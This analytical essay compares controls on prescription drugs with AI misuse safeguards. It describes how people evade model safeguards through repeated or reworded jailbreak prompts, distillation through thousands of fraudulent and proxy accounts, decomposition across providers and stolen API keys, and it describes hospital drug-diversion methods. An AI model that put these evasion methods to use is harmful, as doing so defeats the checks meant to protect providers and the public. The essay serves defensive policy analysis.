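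A user who just repeats a prompt gains less than the formula suggests. Model outputs are partly random, so a prompt that fails once can succeed later, but the result will often be the same. Suppose a model always refuses half of all harmful prompts and refuses the other half 80% of the time. Its average refusal rate is 90%, as with the doctors. But the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt succeeds at least once in ten attempts is about 45%, compared with 65% for independent gatekeepers, because repetition never helps with the first half.

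Users can also try again with different wording. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks. At that rate, someone who drew ten prompts at random from a large collection would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusal training, although they would still have to get past the classifiers and account checks. A doctor shopper has to travel, wait and pay a fee for each attempt, while an AI user only has to type for a few seconds, or do almost nothing if a program sends the prompts.

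Anthropic tries to withhold the step-by-step reasoning that its Claude models produce before they answer, which some AI developers want because it makes good training material for rival models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract this reasoning. The safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the developer then ran a much larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked.

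Anthropic doesn't say how many of the techniques worked. Even if each had only a one in 1,000 chance, 12,000 independent attempts would yield about 12 successes, and the chance of none would be less than one in 100,000. The safeguards would have a refusal rate of 99.9%, which is excellent by the usual measure, but they would still fail against someone able to keep trying.

The second stage of that campaign has no good equivalent in medicine. A patient with a convincing story has to tell it again to every new doctor, and some won't believe it. But a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards will probably work from any account with the same model and safeguards, and the person who finds it can share it with others.

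Correlated failures help the provider once it knows about them, because it can block a technique for every user in one update. A medical board that learns of a new trick has to warn thousands of doctors, some of whom may not read the warning. A provider should therefore measure how many attempts it takes to find a prompt that works and how long that prompt keeps working, because a refusal rate for single prompts doesn't measure either.

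### Thousands of accounts

The best-documented AI counterpart to doctor shopping is distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission, and the company doesn't sell access in China.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of evading both restrictions. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

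The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a programmer who used Claude every day could easily reach. Some accounts were busier, since Moonshot used "hundreds" of them and they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. But in some later campaigns, the typical account had very few exchanges. The table adds the cases that Anthropic published in September and an earlier count of Alibaba's activity from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

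| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Per account per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 | not known | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | about 1,150 | about 26 | Lawfare |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 | about 860 | Anthropic |
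| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 | about 13 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot, 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | fewer than 6 | Anthropic |

On Alibaba's busiest day, an account sent a request every 100 seconds around the clock, which a simple volume limit might catch. No usable limit would catch an account that sent fewer than six requests a day. The drug researchers' thresholds have the same weakness, but the problem is worse here because the developers could choose how thinly to spread their traffic.

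Most of this traffic came through proxy services, businesses that resell access to models in places where the provider doesn't offer it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. In Alibaba's case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

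Claude would answer most of these developers' individual requests no matter who asked, so they were mostly not asking until a gatekeeper agreed. They spread their requests over many accounts so that nobody would notice the total, just as a doctor shopper uses a different pharmacy for each prescription.

### How Anthropic found the pattern

Anthropic's example prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns.

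Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure that carried the requests to work out who was behind the accounts. Some of the Moonshot data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

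Linking accounts in a proxy network is harder than finding doctor shoppers. McDonald and Carlson could link prescriptions because most patients gave their real names, and they lost track of the patients who used aliases. Nearly every account in a proxy network is an alias, so Anthropic had to link accounts by their behaviour, which works best when there is a lot of activity to compare. Sixteen million exchanges on a few subjects leave a strong pattern, but a person who made forty attempts from five accounts to get one dangerous answer would leave a faint one.

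Even distillation doesn't always need many accounts. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them, and building 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. At 670 exchanges per account, eight accounts would have been enough to collect those answers.

That example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs*, AsiaOne, 2026). Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*,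 AsiaOne, 2026).

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, but the US government has made similar ones. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The three agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

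Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped the Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. China's commerce ministry has also said that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). These disagreements do not affect the evidence about accounts, which is the part relevant to access controls.

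### When no single provider sees the whole

The developers also shopped among providers. NSA, CISA and FBI say the developers spread their operations over several companies and platforms to avoid detection at any single point, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, which trades outside China as Z.ai, looked for a more lenient gatekeeper. Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity abilities from Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

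Decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into permissible pieces, are also harder to spot when the pieces go to different providers. Repeated attempts leave refusals that a provider can count, but a well-divided task may leave none, because each gatekeeper sees only an acceptable request and is right to approve it given what it can see. A provider can look for related pieces among its own accounts, as OpenAI tries to do with its monitoring, but it can't see what the same person asked elsewhere.

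The agencies therefore advise model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, roughly as American states did when they built prescription databases to combat doctor shopping (see "Shared records of who has asked for what"). The agencies also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make them less useful to a rival. Altering answers requires an accurate detector, because an honest user flagged by mistake may rely on a degraded answer, whereas after a refusal they would know to ask somewhere else.

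## Forged prescriptions, stolen credentials and identity checks

Doctor shoppers get real prescriptions from doctors, while forgers only have to convince a pharmacist. Some forgers steal blank prescription forms or print their own, and others alter the drug or the quantity on a genuine prescription. US pharmacies accept some prescriptions by phone, so a caller can also pretend to work for a doctor. Forgers and callers usually use the name and DEA registration number of a real prescriber, who may know nothing about it.

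*Prescription Drug Diversion*, a study of three US metropolitan areas, lists theft, forgery and seeking out lenient doctors or pharmacists as the main ways people illegally get drugs from medical sources. Forgery's share is hard to estimate because pharmacies record a sale on an undetected forged prescription as an ordinary sale. The number of forgeries detected depends heavily on how carefully pharmacists look for them.

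Figures for other routes only loosely limit how much diversion could involve forged prescriptions. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*, a review, cites studies that linked 21% to 32% of prescription overdose deaths to doctor shopping, but it describes doctor shopping's share of all diverted drugs as unknown. It also cites a national survey in which 20% of people who used opioids non-medically got them from more than one prescriber, and the rest got them from friends, relatives, dealers or strangers. This suggests that few of them forged prescriptions for their own use. But the survey answers identify only their immediate source. If a dealer gets tablets with forged prescriptions and sells them to fifty people, all fifty will say they got the drug from a dealer.

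### How an electronic prescription works

In 2010, the DEA began to let doctors prescribe controlled drugs electronically, with security requirements that paper prescriptions don't have. The first is identity proofing, which establishes that applicants are who they claim to be. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*, a doctor in private practice applies to a federally approved company, which checks the doctor's identity in person or remotely. The company must issue the credential through two channels, such as email and post, so a thief who controls only the doctor's email can't activate it. A hospital may instead check its own staff by comparing each person with their government photo ID and confirming that their state licence and DEA registration are current.

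Doctors who have proved their identity still can't sign prescriptions until two people give them permission in the prescribing software. In a private practice, one of these two people checks that the doctor's licence and DEA registration are in good standing. One person enters the permission, and the other, who must be registered with DEA, approves it with a separate credential. A dishonest receptionist acting alone therefore can't add an invented doctor. The practice must withdraw permission on the day it discovers that a doctor has left, a registration has expired or a credential has gone missing.

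To sign an electronic prescription for a controlled substance, a doctor needs two of three things: a password or other secret, a physical device known as a hard token, and a biometric such as a fingerprint. The rules allow a biometric reader to accept the wrong person at most once in 1,000 comparisons. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* explains that a password alone isn't enough because other people can observe, guess or hack it and use it without the doctor's knowledge, whereas a doctor is likely to notice a missing token.

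Several of the rules deal with tricks that work on paper. The screen has to show the patient's name, the drug, the quantity and the prescriber while the doctor signs. One signature can cover several drugs for one patient, but never several patients. Any change to the required information after signing cancels the prescription, so nobody can turn 10 tablets into 100 on the way to the pharmacy. The software can't send a prescription that someone has already printed, and copies printed after sending must be labeled as not for dispensing.

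The software must also keep a protected record of who created, changed, signed or sent each prescription and who changed anyone's permissions. It checks this record every day for signs of tampering or unauthorised access. If staff conclude that an incident could have compromised prescriptions, they have one business day to tell the DEA and the software provider.

Within seven days of the end of each calendar month, doctors receive a log of the controlled drugs prescribed in their name that month. A doctor who reads the log can spot prescriptions that somebody else signed. But a false prescription dated 1 January might not appear in a log until 7 February unless the doctor asks for one sooner.

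These requirements establish who signed a prescription, but under the regulations the doctor and the pharmacist remain responsible for judging whether the patient needs the drug. A check on a person can cover their identity, their professional standing (the licence, job or track record that gives them a reason to have access) or their purpose (what they intend to do with a particular drug or answer). Electronic prescribing checks a doctor's identity and standing thoroughly and leaves the people who handle each prescription to judge purpose.

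### When the credential becomes the target

Electronic signing should stop most crude forgery where pharmacies accept only electronic prescriptions. But DEA's rules still allow doctors to sign prescriptions on paper and pharmacies to fill them, so a mandate has to come from elsewhere, such as state law, which can be stricter. Without a mandate, even a doctor who signs everything electronically gets limited protection, because a forger can present a paper prescription in that doctor's name.

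Counting forgeries before and after a mandate would be a poor way to measure its effect. Many states were also introducing must-access rules in the 2010s, so forgeries might have fallen because more people were consulting dispensing records. Forgers might also have switched from paper to doctors' accounts, in which case pharmacies would report fewer forgeries even though the same drugs were still being diverted. A fairer test would compare states that introduced mandates at different times and count hijacked accounts as well as forged paper. DEA's explanation of its rules is based on how they work, which is convincing for altered or invented paper but much less so for the misuse of real accounts.

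A stolen credential is far more useful to a criminal than a stolen pad. Suppose, for illustration, that each pharmacist spots one paper forgery in five. Someone who takes ten forgeries to ten pharmacists has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of getting them all filled. Prescriptions signed with a stolen credential have valid signatures, so checking the signature catches none of them, though the pharmacist can still question the dose or the patient.

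DEA rules require doctors to report a lost or compromised credential within one business day of discovering it, and those who don't may be held responsible for whatever someone else signs with it. Doctors must also report any prescription issued under their registration that they didn't sign. Those who share a credential can lose their registration. That penalty is necessary because a busy doctor who gives an assistant both the token and the password removes the protection even though nothing was stolen.

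A fraudster might instead try to obtain a new credential in a real doctor's name. Two-factor signing would not stop this, because the fraudster would hold both factors. The only defences are the identity check, the licence check and the two people who control permissions, so the system's security depends on how carefully the checks are done and permissions are granted.

### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

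AI providers face the same problem when people open accounts under false pretences. In its February 2026 report on distillation, Anthropic said that people most commonly exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations to set up fraudulent accounts. It said it had strengthened verification for all three.

A likely reason is that such applicants are hard to check. Students have no professional record, a startup may be a month old, and an independent researcher may have no employer who can vouch for them. A provider that wants to serve these people has to accept weaker evidence, which impostors can supply too. Anthropic's finding predates its current cybersecurity programme and concerns accounts wanted largely for bulk copying, so it doesn't show how often the newer checks fail. But Anthropic now admits independent security researchers to the lowest tier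 of that programme, and they are hard to check for the same reasons.

Identity checks should work best against large-scale fraud, because a proxy network with many accounts would need a different document and face for each one. But someone who wants a single dangerous answer needs only one account and may be willing to open it with a genuine passport.

Anthropic has also begun to use identity checks on ordinary accounts that it finds suspicious. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes a policy, effective 8 July, that may require users to supply a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. An Anthropic spokesman said the policy applies to a small group of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. An outside company, Persona, runs the checks,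 and users have criticised its data retention policies.

An identity check lets honest users keep their accounts after a mistaken flag and makes it harder for banned users to return under another name. However, a passport isn't evidence of what the user was doing when the classifier flagged the account.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one level of access to three. The programme does not change Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, including biology.

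The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic asks applicants to verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Individuals need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic lists no professional certificate among the requirements for this tier, so the main evidence of an applicant's professional standing and purpose is their own description.

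Red Team Access is open only to organisations and covers penetration testing and the development of attack code. Here Anthropic asks for evidence of professional standing, which varies with the applicant:

| Applicant | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Established testing firm | One of: authority to assign entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws; full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams; a recent credit for a flaw in CVE; a testing accreditation |
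| Smaller testing firm with none of these | A business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
| A company's own testing team | Proof of a security programme, details of the team, confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and one of: certificates, public work or a redacted test report |
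| Government testing team | The same as a company's team, without the proof of a security programme |

Some of these requirements are much stronger than others. Accreditation means another body has examined the firm. Credit for finding a flaw shows skill, which a capable attacker also has. The one-year rule for smaller firms makes it harder to set up a company just for the application, although a patient fraudster could wait a year.

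Anthropic says it can review evidence faster when it can check that evidence independently, for example in a public registry or certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. A registry entry, like the dispensing history the Australian pharmacists relied on, is hard for the requester to change.

The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government. Each applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.

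An unsuccessful applicant can try again after seven days, much as a patient can try another doctor or a user another prompt. But the wait limits an applicant to about 52 attempts a year, while a user can send thousands of prompts an hour.

### Keys that expire

Each tier also has rules to keep unapproved people from using approved access. Many customers connect software to Claude with an API key, a string of characters that the software sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can use the account. Anthropic lets ordinary customers create keys that never expire, but members of the Cyber Verification Program who use keys must replace them at least every seven days.

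If a thief copies a seven-day key at a random point before it expires, it will work for another three and a half days on average. That is much better than a key that never expires, but it still gives an automated attacker a lot of time. A thief working at the pace of Alibaba's accounts on their busiest day would get about 3,000 exchanges from one stolen key. A thief who still has access to the customer's key storage can also take the next key.

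From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, which became generally available in June, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). The customer's software presents a signed statement from a login system the customer already runs. Anthropic checks it against rules the customer has set and returns a temporary token. These tokens last only minutes, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, so a stolen one quickly becomes useless. An intruder who takes over the customer's login system, the obvious next target, could still request new tokens.

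Anthropic's instructions for the two higher tiers are inconsistent. The application requirements call for replacing keys every seven days, but the setup instructions for its developer console require turning API keys off.

Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant authentication from 15 December. Phishing means tricking people into entering login details on a fake site. A resistant method, such as a hardware security key, works only on the real site, so the victim has no reusable code to give away. Red Team Access already requires this, along with company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff.

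Organisations declare that these controls are in place. Anthropic's software can enforce some of the declarations, for example by keeping a customer's workspace inactive until the key settings comply. It can't confirm a background check in the same way, so a careless or dishonest organisation could get access by claiming controls it doesn't have.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, covers defensive work and is open to individuals and organisations. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and codes sent by text message or email. They must also register at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key. They can start the identity check only after doing this. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the account requirements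 or lose access.

The physical key holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI doesn't accept a login secret stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager instead. It also uses signed information from the key to check that the key's model is acceptable. Someone who steals a password remotely can't sign in with it alone, because signing in requires one of the devices or other secure methods that the user registered.

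Thieves often get around strong logins by persuading support staff to reset an account. OpenAI's staff can't reset the password or switch off the security setting for these users. A user who has lost every way to sign in must enter a recovery key and wait 48 hours. Without a recovery key, the user may lose the account permanently. Users who turn the setting off or no longer have a qualifying key can lose their Daybreak approval and must repeat the identity check to reapply.

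A security key ties an account to whoever registered the key, so if an identity check approves an impostor, the key will protect the impostor's account as well as it protects anyone else's. OpenAI has had to correct a technical fault in its verification process. It withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised and asked the holders to apply again. Its notice doesn't specify what went wrong.

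Daybreak Red covers authorised penetration testing and the development of attack code. Only organisations can apply, although OpenAI notes that some individuals have access as exceptions. Red requires separate approval and stronger verification than Blue, and OpenAI may review the whole organisation instead of checking one person's identity. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's cybersecurity abilities and planned work. It weighs the intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant can help improve security more widely.

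Organisations must pass stricter checks to get fewer refusals from the stronger models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires Red and a further approval. Requests to it through OpenAI's API must also come from an approved network address, so a stolen API key wouldn't be enough on its own.

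### Trusted access in biology

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-sciences research, relies even more heavily on verification. OpenAI trained version 5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and describes trusted access and responsible deployment as the primary safeguard. A general model may still refuse an impostor who gets past the account checks, but GPT-Rosalind would be much less likely to.

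OpenAI therefore gives access mainly through institutions. It offers the model to companies for approved research workflows, subject to a governance review, and to government and public-health teams, through reviewed access, for work with a clear public benefit. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several early partners, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development, and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which helps companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

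A national laboratory's standing is easy to confirm. Smaller teams can apply for free access through OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. OpenAI asks applicants with an existing project to explain how it will improve society's resilience, which checks their purpose more specifically than a general job description would. Unlike Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, OpenAI's announcement doesn't list required documents, so it is hard to judge how an unfamiliar applicant would support its claims.

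*BioTIER* suggests where verification could fit in a general model. The benchmark divides its 542 prompts into three sets. The most dangerous set has 249 prompts on matters such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, which a model should refuse to answer for almost everyone. Another 149 concern research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods for engineering viruses, and a model should answer them for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, and a model should always answer them. A user's identity and standing would therefore decide access only to the middle set. Liu, a user who applied to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, reports in the blog post *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the company also has a verification programme for life sciences.

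### What each programme tests

The programmes differ most in how they treat professional standing and purpose:

| Programme | Identity | Professional standing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electronic prescribing | Identity proofing | Current licence and DEA registration | Doctor and pharmacist judge each prescription |
| Anthropic, flagged accounts | Government ID and selfie | Not tested | Not tested |
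| Anthropic, Defense Access | Photo ID; business details for organisations | Applicant's description | Applicant's description |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Business verification | Accreditation, certificates or past work | Description of use; company and government teams confirm that tests are authorised |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Business verification | In-depth review with the US government | Authority to test critical systems; need for the tier |
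| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Identity check | No certificate in the setup steps | Intended use considered |
| Daybreak Red | Organisation-level verification | Organisation's abilities | Planned work considered |
| GPT-Rosalind | Reviewed access, mainly through institutions | Companies, public bodies and vetted developers | Approved workflow, mission or project |

An applicant's professional standing can be partial evidence of its purpose. A firm with an accreditation and paying clients has a lawful reason to write attack code and could lose its business if it misuses the access. Anthropic looks beyond the applicant's own credentials and also considers who the work is ultimately for and the risk that capabilities "could be diverted".

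The AI programmes check a user's purpose much less often than drug control does. A doctor makes a new decision for each patient, and a pharmacist reviews it. A security firm explains its work when it applies and can then make thousands of requests under the same approval. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but a careful malicious user won't state it. After approval, the provider relies mainly on its remaining safeguards and on monitoring to notice when the firm's work no longer matches its description.

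A provider could come closer to the prescription model by asking for the system owner's written permission before each penetration test. The document would name the systems and dates, and the provider could limit the model's help to those. This would suit a planned test of a bank better than an emergency response or open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance what the work will involve. The provider would also need to verify the owner's signature, or people would forge permission letters as they forge paper prescriptions.

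## People with lawful access who pass it on

Checks on identity and professional standing happen before anyone supplies the drug. A nurse who draws up fentanyl, a strong opioid, for a hospital patient has already passed these checks, and a patient who takes tablets home has already satisfied a doctor and a pharmacist. Either can still give the drug to someone else, and the nurse can also keep it. An AI company that has approved a security firm has the same problem, because it depends on the firm's staff not to share their access.

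### How hospital staff take drugs

Most hospitals keep opioids in automated dispensing cabinets. According to the Maryland Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Public Health Vulnerability Review* (2013), a nurse logs in with a code or fingerprint and selects a patient and a drug, and the cabinet opens a drawer if a doctor has ordered that drug. The nurse counts the stock, and the cabinet records who took how much. If the patient needs less than the syringe holds, the nurse squirts the rest into a disposal container, a step hospitals call wasting, while a colleague watches.

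Hospital staff have found ways around the controls on drugs. *Diversion of Controlled Drugs in Hospitals* (Fan, Tscheng and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 312 articles and found methods of diversion at every stage from ordering to disposal. A nurse can withdraw a dose for a patient who left days ago, because some drug cabinets are slow to remove discharged patients from their lists. Someone can also take a drug and cancel the transaction so the recorded stock doesn't change. A thief who has to discard a drug in front of a witness can replace it with saline first, since the two look the same, and some witnesses sign without watching.

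Fan and colleagues trace most of these methods to two weaknesses: staff can falsify the records, and drugs are often left unguarded. Some rules are almost impossible to follow. For example, a nurse who must never leave a prepared syringe unattended may also have to fetch supplies from another room.

The review lists dozens of safeguards, such as buying drugs in single doses so that little is left over, and cancelling a person's cabinet access as soon as they change jobs. Many are sensible, but hardly anyone has tested them. Of the 312 articles, 137 came from peer-reviewed sources and one was a randomised controlled trial. Commentaries and reports were the largest group. Becton Dickinson, which makes dispensing cabinets, funded the review through its Canadian company, though Fan and colleagues say it had no part in the design or the writing. *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance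 Disposals*, from a San Francisco veterans' hospital, describes the evidence that cabinets reduce diversion as limited and calls disposal an "honor system".

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many health workers divert drugs. The San Francisco study gives a range of 1% to 8%. *Controlled Substance Waste* puts it at 10% or more but says the true extent is unknown. The two estimates may measure different things, since someone who stole a vial twenty years ago would count in a lifetime figure but not in a current one. Another common figure, that about 10% of American health workers abuse controlled drugs, includes people who buy them on the street.

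Hospitals' loss reports also don't show how common diversion is. In Canada, 79% of these reports record an "unexplained" loss, which could be theft, a spill or a counting error. The number of reports there doubled each year from 2015, but the increase could as easily come from better counting as from more theft. In a survey of 119 workers in two Canadian emergency departments, *Unveiling hidden connections* found that 59% were unsure whether diversion was a problem in the country's hospitals, though about 70% were confident in their own unit's safeguards.

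### Searching the cabinet records

A cabinet's records become more useful when someone compares them with other records. If a nurse took out two vials, charted one as given and wasted none, one vial is missing. Checking this by hand takes an investigator between 4 and 20 hours per clinician.

Knight, May and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, tested software that does the comparison automatically. It combined data from dispensing cabinets, patient records, stock systems, drug wholesalers and, at most sites, staff time clocks. It then gave every movement of a drug a risk score. Warning signs included wasting a drug more than four hours after taking it out, wasting a full dose, and taking a drug without recording that the patient received it.

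The researchers ran the software on 27.9 million past transactions from ten hospitals. The staff included 22 nurses whom the hospitals had already caught diverting drugs. The software flagged all 22, and each nurse's first alert came before the hospital's own investigation. The median lead was 74 days and the mean was 160, with a range of 7 to 579.

These results are much weaker than they look, because the study didn't measure how quickly the software flagged honest nurses. The researchers defined high-risk transactions as the top 2% by risk. If the software also flagged 2% of the historical records, it produced about 557,000 alerts, or roughly 27 for each clinician. An alarm that went off at random for 2% of transactions would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of flagging a nurse at least once in the first 100 transactions, and the average clinician made more than 1,300. One of the successful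 early alerts came at 12:36 am on 1 January 2015, at the very start of that hospital's data. It may have been a real sign of theft, but a very sensitive alarm would also produce an alert that early.

The software's reported accuracy of 96.3% has a similar problem, because it measures how well the software reproduced the researchers' own definition of a risky transaction, which may not match actual theft. Knight and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested for false alarms or for cases the hospitals had missed, and said they were studying both. Knight and May worked for Invistics, the company that sells the software. A better test would rank all the nurses by their alerts and check how near the top the 22 came.

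The time saved on investigations is a more convincing benefit. Users reported that checking a clinician's records took 10 to 30 minutes with the combined data. A hospital that can clear an innocent nurse in half an hour can handle many more false alarms than one that needs two days.

The study also gives a rough idea of how often hospitals catch nurses who divert drugs. The three health systems that supplied cases had 11,541 nurses in the data and caught 22 of them over periods of 8 to 24 months, or about 0.19% of nurses a year. If 1% of those nurses, the low end of the San Francisco range, were diverting drugs, the hospitals caught fewer than one in five of the nurses doing it.

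AI providers already have their usage records in one place, but they lack a record of what work was authorised, which hospitals have in the patient's chart. A security firm has that information in its contracts and staff rotas. It could compare those records with its own model usage and look for work on systems that no client had asked it to test, or for requests made from a tester's account while the tester was on holiday.

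### David Kwiatkowski's employers

David Kwiatkowski was a radiographer who operated imaging equipment in hospital heart units across the United States. He carried hepatitis C, a blood-borne liver virus. According to Relias Media's *Multistate Drug Diverter's Plea Denied, Faces 29 More Years*, he stole syringes of the painkiller fentanyl that nurses had prepared for patients, injected himself, refilled the contaminated syringes with saline, and put them back. Patients then received contaminated saline instead of fentanyl. Federal officials eventually counted 45 infected patients, two of whom died, and in 2013 a court sentenced him to 39 years in prison.

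Several employers had dismissed or suspended him years earlier. Maryland's health department, which investigated because he had worked in four of the state's hospitals, pieced together the history:

| Date | Hospital | What happened there | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | University of Michigan Hospital | It suspended him over suspected diversion, and he resigned | He denied any suspension when he applied for a Maryland licence |
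| May 2008 | University of Pittsburgh Medical Center–Presbyterian | It dismissed him after a colleague allegedly saw him hide a fentanyl syringe in his clothes | His staffing agency, Maxim, judged the claim unsubstantiated and later placed him in Maryland |
| February 2009 | Southern Maryland Hospital | It dismissed him for falsifying timesheets and forging a supervisor's signature | He denied any dismissal, and Maryland renewed his licence |
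| April 2010 | Arizona Heart Hospital | It dismissed him after a colleague found him unresponsive near a fentanyl syringe | His agency reported him to two regulators, and one took no action |
| After May 2010 | Hays Medical Center, Kansas | A manager wrote that he lied constantly and should not return | He found work in Georgia and then New Hampshire |

By March 2013, the department had linked 43 infections to him: five in Maryland, six at Hays and 32 at Exeter Hospital in New Hampshire. All occurred at hospitals where he worked after Pittsburgh dismissed him.

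Employers did not share this information for several reasons. Many hospitals would confirm only a former employee's dates of work, because they feared a defamation suit. For seventeen years, Maryland law had protected employers who gave honest references, but none of the people the investigators interviewed knew about it. One Maryland manager had told colleagues that Kwiatkowski was searching disposal bins for narcotics. When a staffing agency later asked for a reference, the same manager wrote that "David is very professional and worked very hard".

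The agencies also had a financial reason not to ask too many questions, since hospitals paid them only for successful placements. Before Kwiatkowski went to Hays, an employee at the agency Medical Solutions told a superior that Kwiatkowski's previous agency, SpringBoard, would not rehire him. The superior sent back an approval 35 minutes later, with a smiley face. The investigators found no sign that Medical Solutions asked SpringBoard why or warned Hays.

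Maryland's licensing board relied on applicants to disclose past suspensions and dismissals. Its staff contacted only the employers named in those disclosures, so when Kwiatkowski said he had none, they contacted none of his employers. A typical application took about 20 minutes to process, and staff said they had no time to call anyone else.

SpringBoard reported Kwiatkowski after the Arizona incident. Arizona's board opened an investigation at once, and he surrendered his licence there. The American Registry of Radiologic Technologists, whose certificate Maryland and many other states required, received the same complaint but didn't ask Arizona for its evidence. It appears to have relied on a letter in which Kwiatkowski said he had felt ill and passed out. It closed the case nine months after the complaint, about three months before he started at Exeter.

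A federal database of disciplinary actions might have helped, but it couldn't accept reports that a hospital had dismissed a radiographer. No Maryland hospital reported a "significant loss" of narcotics to the DEA in connection with the radiographer. The rules let hospitals decide what was significant, and local DEA officials told the investigators that they had to concentrate on larger thefts.

Hospitals that stay silent about diversion run a legal risk. McGuireWoods, a law firm, describes a $3.2 million settlement that followed the death of a paediatric anaesthesiologist. At one of the two facilities involved, the DEA identified 360 violations, of which four were failures to report theft or loss and 356 concerned electronic order records. Investigators can count missing paperwork much more easily than unrecorded thefts.

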